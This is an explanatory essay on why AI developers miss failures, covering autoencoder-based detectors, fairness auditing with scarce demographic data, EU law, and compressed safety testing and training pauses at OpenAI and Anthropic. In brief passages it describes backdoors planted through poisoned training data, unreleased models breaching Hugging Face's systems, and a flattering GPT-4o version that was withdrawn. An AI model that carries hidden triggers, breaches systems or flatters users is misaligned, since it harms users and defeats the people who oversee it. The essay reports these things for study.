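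In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the method on a practical task, detecting users who ask a chatbot for something harmful. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including some with new jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards). They compared the method with a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the activations.

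The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. One with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to make research on autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

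*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests whether practitioners get better results when they can choose autoencoders alongside other methods. For each of 113 classification tasks, an imaginary practitioner tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data and applies it to new data. The researchers compared the results with and without autoencoders among the options. With plenty of data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding autoencoders slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also did not help when data was scarce or unbalanced.

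The same researchers write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a simple but strong method to compare against. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the two teams are not fully independent.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that these were the wrong tasks. In each one, the researcher already knew which concept to look for. They argue that autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because autoencoders produce a list of candidate concepts. For example, researchers have used them to find out which ideas in a headline predict clicks and what a language model represents when it adds two numbers.

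Tools that reveal unsuspected problems would be valuable for hazard diagnosis, because people in the experiments with faulty models often failed to think of the problem. In one success of this kind, Smith and colleagues' autoencoders revealed that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences. But Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in datasets equally well with simpler methods. The examples that Peng and colleagues describe in detail also come from research, and do not show that a product team would find more failures.

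Autoencoders have had some practical use even for known concepts. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) cites a report from the interpretability company Goodfire about using them at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, to detect personal information. Peng and colleagues also mention increasingly positive results, especially when cost matters, since a company may accept a slightly less accurate detector if it is much cheaper to run.

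### In defence of benchmarks and basic research

Researchers test methods on shared data because otherwise nobody could tell whether a better score came from the method or from easier data. A product team choosing between two suppliers' models also needs this kind of comparison. Hutchinson and colleagues find it unsurprising that researchers measure accuracy on data like the training data, because this tests whether a learning method generalises at all.

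Shared benchmarks would have prevented some of the flaws in the testing papers. Ghamizi and colleagues recommend established collections of models and attacks, so that researchers cannot make a method look good by testing it on a weak model. Similarly, Smith and colleagues discovered the linear probe's success by comparing it with autoencoders on the same prompts.

It may also be unreasonable to expect basic research to be useful immediately. In December 2025, the DeepMind team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it now measures progress on concrete tasks and designs new methods only when simple ones have failed. One reader commented that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will matter, citing Newton and Darwin. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Christopher Potts compares interpretability with post-training, the later stage of a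 language model's training. Post-training researchers also faced reports that apparent breakthroughs came from contaminated data, but they kept working and made progress without declaring a crisis.

These are good reasons to fund work on autoencoders, but they give a developer no reason to use one this year. They are also a weak defence of the testing papers, which presented methods for finding and fixing errors. A fair test of such a method has to compare it with what a developer would otherwise do, such as training for longer.

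### Novelty and upkeep

Researchers could in principle build both shared datasets for research and the more specific ones that product teams may need, but academic publishing may discourage the specific ones. Hutchinson and colleagues noticed that very few of the 200 papers they examined offered only a new dataset for an existing task. A dataset of workplace conversations for measuring stereotypes would be a contribution of this kind. Hutchinson and colleagues suspect that reviewers favour a new model, task or metric, but they did not study reviewers' decisions. They also cite earlier work by Birhane and colleagues, who found that machine learning papers emphasise accuracy, generalisation and novelty and give little attention to values such as safety.

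One participant in Harvey and colleagues' study considered building an instrument for a European language with few digital resources, but decided against it because few people were likely to adopt it.

There is less evidence about maintenance. Only half of the security papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed came with public code, so other people could not repair or adapt the code behind the rest. Mim found poor upkeep in fairness repositories, which we would expect if researchers can publish new methods but not repairs to existing libraries. But the poor upkeep could also be because the repositories had too few users to be worth maintaining, or because their creators had changed jobs.

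## What can developers not diagnose for want of data?

Even a well-designed and well-maintained tool needs data. Developers often do not know who a product's users are, what happens when people use it, or what went into a model that another company trained. People also have good reasons to keep some of this information private.

### Product teams that do not know their users

Holstein and colleagues first interviewed six product managers for half an hour each, then 29 other practitioners for 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees' products included chatbots, web search and tutoring software. In the longer interviews, people recalled fairness problems and imagined what they would have asked an all-knowing oracle at the time. This encouraged them to describe needs that no existing tool could meet.

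An engineer working on automated essay scoring needed high-scoring essays by African American students, but the team's data contained few. The engineer wanted to know how to find more without paying people to score every essay.

The researchers then surveyed 267 practitioners. Respondents were asked only the questions that applied to them, so some percentages cover only a small part of the sample. In this table, "wanted" means respondents rated a kind of help very or extremely useful, and the last column is a rough count calculated from the rounded percentages.

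| Answer | Share of respondents asked | Share of those who gave this answer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted help identifying which groups to consider | 80% | 62% | 132 |
| Wanted tools for testing fairness without each person's demographics | 69% | 70% | 129 |
| Wanted tools to help design test sets | 70% | 66% | 123 |
| Considered fairness when collecting or selecting data | 65% | 58% | 101 |
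| Team had found a possible fairness problem | 63% | 49% | 82 |
| Team had tried to fix a problem by collecting more training data | 21% | 73% | 41 |
| Team had fairness metrics | 26% | 23% | 16 |
| Team ran automated fairness tests | 26% | 20% | 14 |
| Team often found serious problems only after release | not stated | 51% | – |

The 73% who collected more data make up only about 15% of the whole sample. Among respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that some might exist, and 55% thought that some probably or definitely did.

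The participants in this study were probably more interested in fairness than most. Holstein and colleagues looked for interviewees on teams whose products had been in the news for unfairness, and distributed the survey through contacts and social media. Saying a tool would be useful also takes much less effort than using one. But the obstacles the participants described are likely to affect less motivated teams too.

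Most fairness methods need a label for each person, such as sex or ethnicity, but many of the interviewees' teams had this information only for whole regions or organisations, or not at all. In the United States, for example, school policies and privacy law typically prohibit companies from collecting it about pupils. Figures for a whole school are a poor substitute because, as one interviewee pointed out, perhaps only the gifted pupils use the product.

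Teams also did not always know which characteristics to ask about. For software that evaluates writing, one technical director thought that whether the writer was a native speaker might matter more than ethnicity or gender. Another team's image captioner misidentified major celebrities from some countries. The obvious fix was to add more pictures of them, but nobody on the team knew what they all looked like. One developer said they could have done this for Beyoncé but not for a celebrity from Taiwan.

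### Why companies know age and gender but rarely race

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations who worked on bias or on the rules for using demographic data (*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, 2020). Four-fifths of the interviewees worked in the United States, and almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier.

Almost every company that collected its own data had people's age and gender, and often used them to look for bias. Few practitioners had data on race, except in employment, healthcare and some financial services, so most did not test for racial bias. A product manager in social media said people ask "Where's race?" every time the team does an assessment.

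One reason is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives special protection to data on race but not on age or gender, and it influenced legal teams even at American companies. Few participants thought it completely banned collecting such data, but their companies generally preferred to avoid the risk. Some also feared that evidence of discrimination could be used against them in court if they had no plan to fix it.

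Users can also be reluctant to provide demographic information. One social media team asked its users whether they would share more of it to make search results more diverse. The consensus was no, because users wondered what the company would then stop showing them.

Teams test for the kinds of unfairness they have data on. One product manager said their team prioritised gender because they could do something about it. This is reasonable, but the failures that matter most may affect a group the team has no data on.

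Some companies have the data but keep it from the developers. At the American financial institutions in the study, engineers never had direct access to customers' race. A compliance team tested each finished model and sent it back if it discriminated. One engineer thought the data was withheld partly to stop people from designing models to get around the test. But this also prevents the engineers, who are best placed to find the cause of a failure, from examining it.

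Hospitals often need demographic data for treatment, and this data can also reveal problems in care. At one healthcare organisation, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff investigated and found that part of the problem was a lack of Spanish-language material about sepsis. The organisation might never have found this out if it had not recorded patients' languages, or if it had removed them from the model to avoid discrimination.

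Developers would miss some failures even with complete records. Andrus and colleagues point out that five characteristics with four options each produce 1,024 possible combinations. A test set of 10,000 people would average about ten people per combination, far too few to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 20%. Some practitioners used written customer feedback to decide which combinations to examine.

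### How guesses hide a gap

A company without data on a characteristic can try to infer it from a proxy, such as a person's name. One of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees, a data scientist working on automated hiring, had a dataset that contained only names and IP addresses, which give a rough location. The team built a program that used these to estimate the probability that a person was of a certain gender or ethnicity, but it was buggy and they decided not to use it. Other interviewees worried that a proxy might itself be biased, so they would have to check their auditing tool for bias too.

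Even an unbiased proxy for group membership can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of group A and 20% of group B, and the groups are the same size. A proxy classifies 80% of each group correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Of the people it places in group A, 80% belong there and 20% belong to group B, so their measured error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. The same calculation gives 18% for group B, so the measured gap is 6 percentage points instead of 10.

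| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Error rate measured with the proxy | 12% | 18% | 6 points |

If $e$ is the share of people whom the proxy puts in the wrong group, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true gap}$$

Here $e$ is 0.2, so the measured gap is 0.6 times the true one. If the proxy were no better than a coin toss, $e$ would be 0.5 and the measured gap would be zero.

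A developer who knows $e$ can divide the measured gap by $1 - 2e$ to recover the true one. But to estimate $e$, the developer needs to know the real characteristics of at least some people. The division also magnifies random variation, so in this example the developer would need almost three times as many cases for an equally precise answer.

The distortion is much worse for small groups. In the earlier example of 10,000 test cases, the model got 40% of a slice of 300 cases wrong, but only 3.9% of the rest. A proxy that was right 80% of the time would assign 240 of the 300 to the slice, along with 1,940 cases that did not belong there. The measured error rates would be 7.9% for the supposed slice and 4.2% for the rest, so a gap of 36 percentage points would appear to be less than four.

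A proxy for group membership can also exaggerate a gap in error rates if its mistakes are related to the model's. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a recruitment model that has trouble with unfamiliar names makes errors on 10% of group A and 20% of group B. Four-fifths of group B have distinctive names, and the model makes errors on 24% of them and 4% of the rest. A proxy based on names puts the people with distinctive names in group B and the rest of group B in group A. If it also misplaces a random fifth of group A, the measured error rates are 8.8% for group A and 21.2% for group B, a gap of 12.4 points instead of 10.

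Some of Andrus and colleagues' participants used proxies only as a rough signal. For instance, they might compare subscription levels for a hint about users' wealth, and investigate further if the difference was large. The arithmetic supports this caution, since a large measured gap is a good reason to investigate, but a small one is weak evidence that a model is fair.

### What European law allows

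The GDPR restricts the use of ethnicity and similar data, and in 2021 it had no specific EU-wide exemption for detecting bias, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explained. The AI Act of 2024 introduced such an exemption for companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. According to *It's complicated* (2025), the exemption did not cover other systems, so a company with an ordinary image captioner could not rely on it.

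The EU widened the exemption in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), it now covers providers of other AI systems and models, and also deployers, the organisations that use a system. They may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct a bias that is likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The organisation must also meet six conditions:

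- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
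- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The regulation does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to, but the EU has postponed that duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The wider exemption removes one legal obstacle, but a company that has never asked for its users' ethnicity still does not know it. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could also keep the data from outside auditors and the suppliers of a model. Because the company must delete the data, it would have to collect it again if a later update brought the bias back.

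### The case against collecting more

Europe's data protection authorities supported the wider exemption but wanted strict limits on it. The law firm Abreu Advogados reports in *opinion on the proposed digital omnibus on ai regulation* that they wanted exceptions kept narrow to prevent abuse, because EU law prohibits processing such data in principle. They recommended allowing the processing only in narrowly defined situations where the risk of harm from bias is demonstrably serious, according to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*. The final law restricts which kinds of bias qualify but does not explicitly require an organisation to demonstrate that the risk is serious.

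One danger is that a company collects data to make a system fairer and then uses it for something else. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of sensitive data collected to correct bias in recruitment and then reused, which would break both the GDPR and the AI Act. A few of the practitioners Andrus and colleagues interviewed were not confident that their own companies would avoid using such data for other purposes.

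Andrus and colleagues argue that before a company collects more data, it should decide what it will do about any unfairness it finds, since people otherwise give up some privacy for nothing. They also want the people concerned to have a say in how the company uses the data. A trusted third party could instead hold the data and run the tests, but it would then have to decide which groups matter, and it might know less about the product.

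These objections are strongest against recording every user's ethnicity, which a company often doesn't need to do. Some companies in the study collected racial data only for user studies and experiments, where participants were paid and gave informed consent, and the work went through strict legal review. With 200 volunteers in each group, a difference between error rates of 10% and 20% would be unlikely to arise by chance. Volunteers may differ from ordinary users, but such a study needs much less personal data and avoids the distortion from a proxy.

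### What happens after release

Even developers who know who their users are need production data to find out what happens to those users. Production data is the record of inputs, outputs and outcomes from a system in real use. Without it, a developer may not notice that users' photographs look nothing like the web images in the test set.

Developers without such records often depend on complaints. A software engineer in Holstein and colleagues' study said that a team learns of fairness problems "if someone raises hell online". But people can complain only about failures they notice. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a model usually cannot see how it treated other applicants, and may assume that someone else was better qualified.

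Confidentiality can prevent developers from examining failures. If a company promises that no employee will read customers' conversations, a developer cannot read 50 failed ones to see what they have in common. Suppliers that sell to other businesses may have even less access. Andrus and colleagues heard of many cases in which suppliers, consultants and auditors had to build models or give advice without seeing the client's data. Some used public datasets from similar fields to identify likely failures. One worked with the client's staff and subject experts to diagram how discrimination could arise, then used the diagram to tell the client where to look. These methods can suggest what might be going wrong, but only the client can check whether those problems are occurring.

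Other teams can see what their systems do. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build software on models that others have trained, and surveyed 86 more. One interviewee received a notification of every prompt and saw the output. Another had customer support transcripts to use in testing for made-up answers. A team with such transcripts can turn past failures into tests and rerun them after every change.

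Lack of access only partly explains why developers know so little about real use. Collecting users' feedback about failures was the least frequent practice in the survey, with an average score of 2.86 out of 4, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. Gao and colleagues think this is partly because developers consider collecting feedback outside their job. Several open-source developers, who were responsible for their whole project, released the software "as is" and rarely looked at feedback afterwards.

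Academic researchers usually have no product and therefore no logs. Companies have reasons not to share theirs, which may contain customers' secrets or evidence of failures. Some people Holstein and colleagues invited to interviews distrusted researchers, who they felt had benefited from publicly criticising companies' products instead of helping to improve them. Others feared giving away trade secrets. Companies that find a one-hour interview too risky are even less likely to hand over their logs.

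Researchers therefore have to rely mostly on public datasets. This probably helps explain why most of the evaluations Hutchinson and colleagues examined used test data much like the training data. A researcher can easily split a public dataset into training and test sets, but needs a company's help to find out what its users do. Tools that researchers develop this way may work well on tidy data but badly on a product's logs, and neither researchers nor developers can easily discover this before a product team tries one.

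### Models that other people trained

Many teams now build products by adapting a pre-trained model, which somebody else has trained on a large general dataset. They often cannot examine that dataset, so they cannot check whether it leaves out some of their users or includes questions from a public benchmark.

In Gao and colleagues' survey, 96% of respondents rated checking the content of pre-training data as very or extremely important. But only three of the 16 interviewees described examining the content of any dataset to understand the risk of failures. One of them would look at a model's page on GitHub or Hugging Face and read some randomly chosen examples.

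The two figures differ sharply, but they come from different people. Survey respondents rated how important a check was, while interviewees described their work and may have left things out. The survey did not ask how often people examined datasets. People can also easily say that a check is important, especially in a survey about failures.

Half of the interviewees relied on the suppliers of their models and data to prevent failures. One said that many people choose models from Meta and don't need to think much about the ethical side. Along with a lack of staff, poor documentation of models and datasets was one of the two highest-rated difficulties in the survey, with an average agreement of 4.26 out of 5. These answers fit the evidence from model cards, most of which leave out the model's limitations.

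Developers can still find many failures without the training data, but it is harder to trace them to their causes. One interviewee's team worked on speech recognition for children in several rural areas. With local organisations, they recorded a range of accents and trained the model further on the recordings. They did not need to know exactly which accents were in the original data to do this.

An attacker who can tamper with the training data may plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to try it, so the model can pass every ordinary test. Some interviewees said they looked for signs of backdoors in the pre-training data, but few developers have access to that data.

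Gao and colleagues also classified 874 reports from a public database of AI incidents. They linked 283 to harmful, biased or inappropriate output, but only four to the content of pre-training data. The true number for pre-training data is probably much higher, because these reports mostly describe what users experienced. A journalist can report what a racist chatbot wrote without anyone outside the company knowing whether the training data caused it.

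European law will give some buyers a right to more information. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new rules for companies that turn somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting it for recruitment. The original supplier must give these companies technical documentation and access for testing, and disclose known limitations and ways the system fails. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or later, and they do not expressly include access to the training data. A supplier can also avoid them by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

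## What does time pressure do to the search for failures?

Even a team with all the data it needs has to find time to examine it, and the rarer the failure it wants to rule out, the more time this takes. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its chatbot gives harmful advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. A tester would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no harmful advice in any of them.

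If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that a conversation is free of failures is $1-p$, and the chance that $n$ independent conversations are all free of them is $(1-p)^n$. The tester has to read enough conversations that, if the failure rate were as high as $p$, a clean result would happen at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

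The last step works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 conversations. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours. Doing the same for each of 20 slices takes 2,000 hours, about a working year for one person.

| Reading time | Cases read | Failure rate that a clean result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 1 in 10 |
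| 1 day | 240 | 1 in 80 |
| 1 week | 1,200 | 1 in 400 |
| 100 hours | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 year | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

If one conversation fails, the tester needs about 4,750 conversations in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim. A chatbot that fails on average once in 2,000 conversations is good enough for this company, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

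Common failures take much less time to find than rare ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 test cases, the model got 40% of a small slice wrong and about 4% of everything else. Ten cases from the slice would contain four errors on average, while ten cases from outside it would contain fewer than one. Reading ten cases from each of 20 slices takes less than seven hours. A tight deadline is therefore a poor explanation for missing a 40% error rate in a group the team could have named, though it is a good one for missing a failure that affects one user in 1,000.

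Employers can also save some time by hiring more testers. Ten testers could read the 3,000 conversations in ten hours each. Extra people help less with steps that must happen in order, such as designing an experiment, studying the result, retraining the model and testing it again.

### How small teams economise

For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), Hopkins and Booth interviewed 17 people, mostly at startups and other small companies. Two worked for publicly traded companies and one for a city government. The smallest companies had fewer than 15 employees.

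Each company evaluated its models differently, but most relied heavily on hand-picked test cases. One interviewee called this first step "weak but useful". Hand-picked cases can reveal a failure quickly if the person choosing them knows where the product is likely to go wrong. They can't show that a failure is rare, because they are not a random sample of what users do.

Many of these teams left part of the testing to their users. Seven interviewees discussed this trade-off. User feedback costs much less than staff testing and shows which errors matter to people, but every mistake reduces users' trust.

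Some ways of saving money made failures harder to fix. Training the same model several times on the same data produces models with different defects, so large technology companies often train several and release the best. Among the companies in the study, only the most technically advanced did this. A pet care startup that analysed videos of dogs could not afford to, and its model sometimes got worse when the team retrained it on more data. The team therefore avoided adding more varied data until users' needs made it necessary. This kept the product stable, but it would also delay fixing a model that did badly on an unusual breed.

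A shopping company recommended products only from a small set of familiar brands because cleaning other brands' data was too expensive. The lack of resources may have caused a failure as well as hidden one, since the system could not recommend a good product from any other brand.

Five interviewees relied on a person to overrule the model when it was wrong. One, at a healthcare startup, considered the model's undetected failures "low risk" because a patient would get a $300 procedure instead of a $50–60 one. Hopkins and Booth object that the patient might not agree. They also cite research showing that people tend to defer to a model even when they would have done better alone.

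None of the interviewees had an effective way to evaluate fairness, and several companies wanted explanation methods but found them too expensive to develop. These teams were often short of money and skilled staff, and a later launch date would not have provided either. The interviews predate ChatGPT, and a team that rents a language model today does not pay to train one. But respondents to Gao and colleagues' 2025 survey were still short of staff.

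### Shortened testing at OpenAI

OpenAI has far more money than these startups, but its employees have complained about deadlines too. The Washington Post reported in July 2024, citing three unnamed people, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests of a new model, GPT-4o, to meet a launch date in May. The tests were part of a new procedure for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

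OpenAI partly confirmed the account. A representative of the team responsible for testing, also unnamed, said the tests took place in a single week, which was enough time to complete them but "squeezed". The team had rehearsed, and it planned to launch an earlier version that it had already tested if it found anything alarming. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

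That week was only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. The launch came more than two months into that period. The two sides agree on the timetable but disagree about whether it was good enough. No source reports that longer testing later found a dangerous ability in GPT-4o, and even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass.

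In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time further. Eight unnamed people, all staff or outside testers, told the newspaper that they now had "just days" for evaluations that once would have taken several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testing took six months for GPT-4 and days for the newer o3. It also reports a complaint that OpenAI tested intermediate versions of its models instead of the released ones.

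OpenAI replied that those versions were nearly identical to the final ones and that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that a team repeats for every model, since a computer can run 3,000 prompts in far less than 100 hours. It is less convincing for a new kind of risk, because somebody first has to work out what to test.

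### How long outside testers get

Public documents provide a check on these unnamed sources. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that laboratories and testers have disclosed. It may contain errors, because it is mostly the work of a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, with some corrections by a person. In this selection, METR is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body.

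| Model | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks (documents differ) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

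These figures broadly support the reports of short testing periods, although METR had longer than "days" for o3. They do not show a steady decline. The comparison with GPT-4 is also uncertain, because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before that launch but did not disclose how long each had access. Most of these periods are well short of the 20 business days or more that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models describes as appropriate for most evaluations. The laboratories' own staff may have tested for longer.

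In another case on the list, a lack of time prevented a diagnosis. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken significant time. Having more testers read more outputs would not have solved this problem.

### Employees who want more caution

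In October 2026 David Robinson made a similar complaint about OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years there, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care, and that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

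Robinson's account deserves more weight than an anonymous one because readers can check who Robinson is and OpenAI can respond to specific claims. But it is still one person's judgement of how much care is enough.

The reports from November concern both OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some fear that executives will put profit first. These claims rest on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some outside the companies, so they don't establish what share of employees agrees. Some sources also doubt that anyone knows how to control these models at all, which is a more serious problem than a tight schedule. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold models back even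 when this is costly.

### Releasing early and fixing what goes wrong

OpenAI releases a system, watches for problems and improves the safeguards, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". The number of conversations available for testing is a strong argument for this approach, since a chatbot with a million conversations a day has 3,000 of them in less than five minutes. These conversations are also real, so there is no distribution shift between the test and actual use. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* accepts that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only in real use, but concludes that regulation should begin earlier.

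However, use reveals a failure only if somebody recognises and reports it. Suppose the chatbot gives harmful advice in 1 in 1,000 conversations and users report one such failure in 100. The company then needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report, and by then about 300 people will have received harmful advice.

In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson objects that learning from mistakes "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Some failures are easy to reverse, as when OpenAI withdrew an over-flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, but a company cannot take back instructions for a weapon once a user has them.

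Early release is therefore a sensible way to test a shirt recommender, since customers can see a bad recommendation and ignore it, but not to test for harms that are irreversible or that victims cannot see. The small-group launches at Microsoft reduce the number of people affected, but also the number of conversations, so rare failures take longer to appear.

Withholding a model from the public does not remove the danger. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a company's employees may misuse a model, that the model may behave badly while they use it, and that thieves may steal its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. It calls for tests earlier in development. *Beware delaying public deployment* likewise warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use.

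Patel (2026), a podcaster, proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that no model should help to build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. Patel thinks this would help companies discover and correct bad behaviour. Companies would still test each model and build safeguards before releasing it. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous to use for developing more powerful models, because a company doing that has to solve all the problems of public release anyway, along with others.

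That last claim is doubtful. A public model has to withstand strangers who try thousands of ways to get help with a bioweapon, while a company can choose and monitor its internal users. A model might be unsafe for the public for that reason alone. Patel is right, though, that a company which doesn't trust its own monitoring has little reason to rely on it during research.

### Slowing down on purpose

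Both companies have recently delayed some of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause followed a breach of Hugging Face's systems by unreleased OpenAI models, and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be extremely capable at hacking. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks, and monitor more of its training. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the account. The new monitoring continues after the pause and needs computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

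On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable but that companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

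Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei would like a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders cannot easily check how much the company loses by the postponement. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replies that somebody would probably expose the pretence.

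Forecasters have estimated how much these measures would slow progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a computer model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to forecast when superintelligence will arrive, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

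| Measure | Forecast | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | Lifland | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | About 2 months for full automation of AI research |

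The postponement has so little effect in the forecast because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, and calls the results for the waiting periods highly uncertain.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecast, since a company can lose much of its lead over a competitor through a delay that has little effect on when dangerous systems arrive.

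The forecast also doesn't measure how much safety work Anthropic can do in the meantime. If engineers need six weeks to protect the next model's weights, the postponement gives them six weeks, even if it slows progress by only two or three days. But researchers who don't yet know how to control much more powerful systems gain only those two or three days before such systems exist.

### A minimum time for testing

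Amodei's waiting period mainly limits speed, and a company could comply with it without running any extra tests. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a rule aimed more directly at finding failures. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model. For a fixed number of days afterwards, employees could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to appear, such as those in long tasks or among many cooperating agents.

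The developer could continue training the model during the wait. The proposal allows this because a ban would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of one version to deal with a specific incident.

A rule like this would make it harder for a company to squeeze its tests into a few days to meet a launch date. Competitors would have to follow it too, so a careful company would not fall behind by waiting. The hash would prevent a company from testing one version and using another, which was one of the complaints about OpenAI. But the right number of days is a guess, and 90 may be far too long for a small change and too short for a new kind of risk.

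### Would more time be enough?

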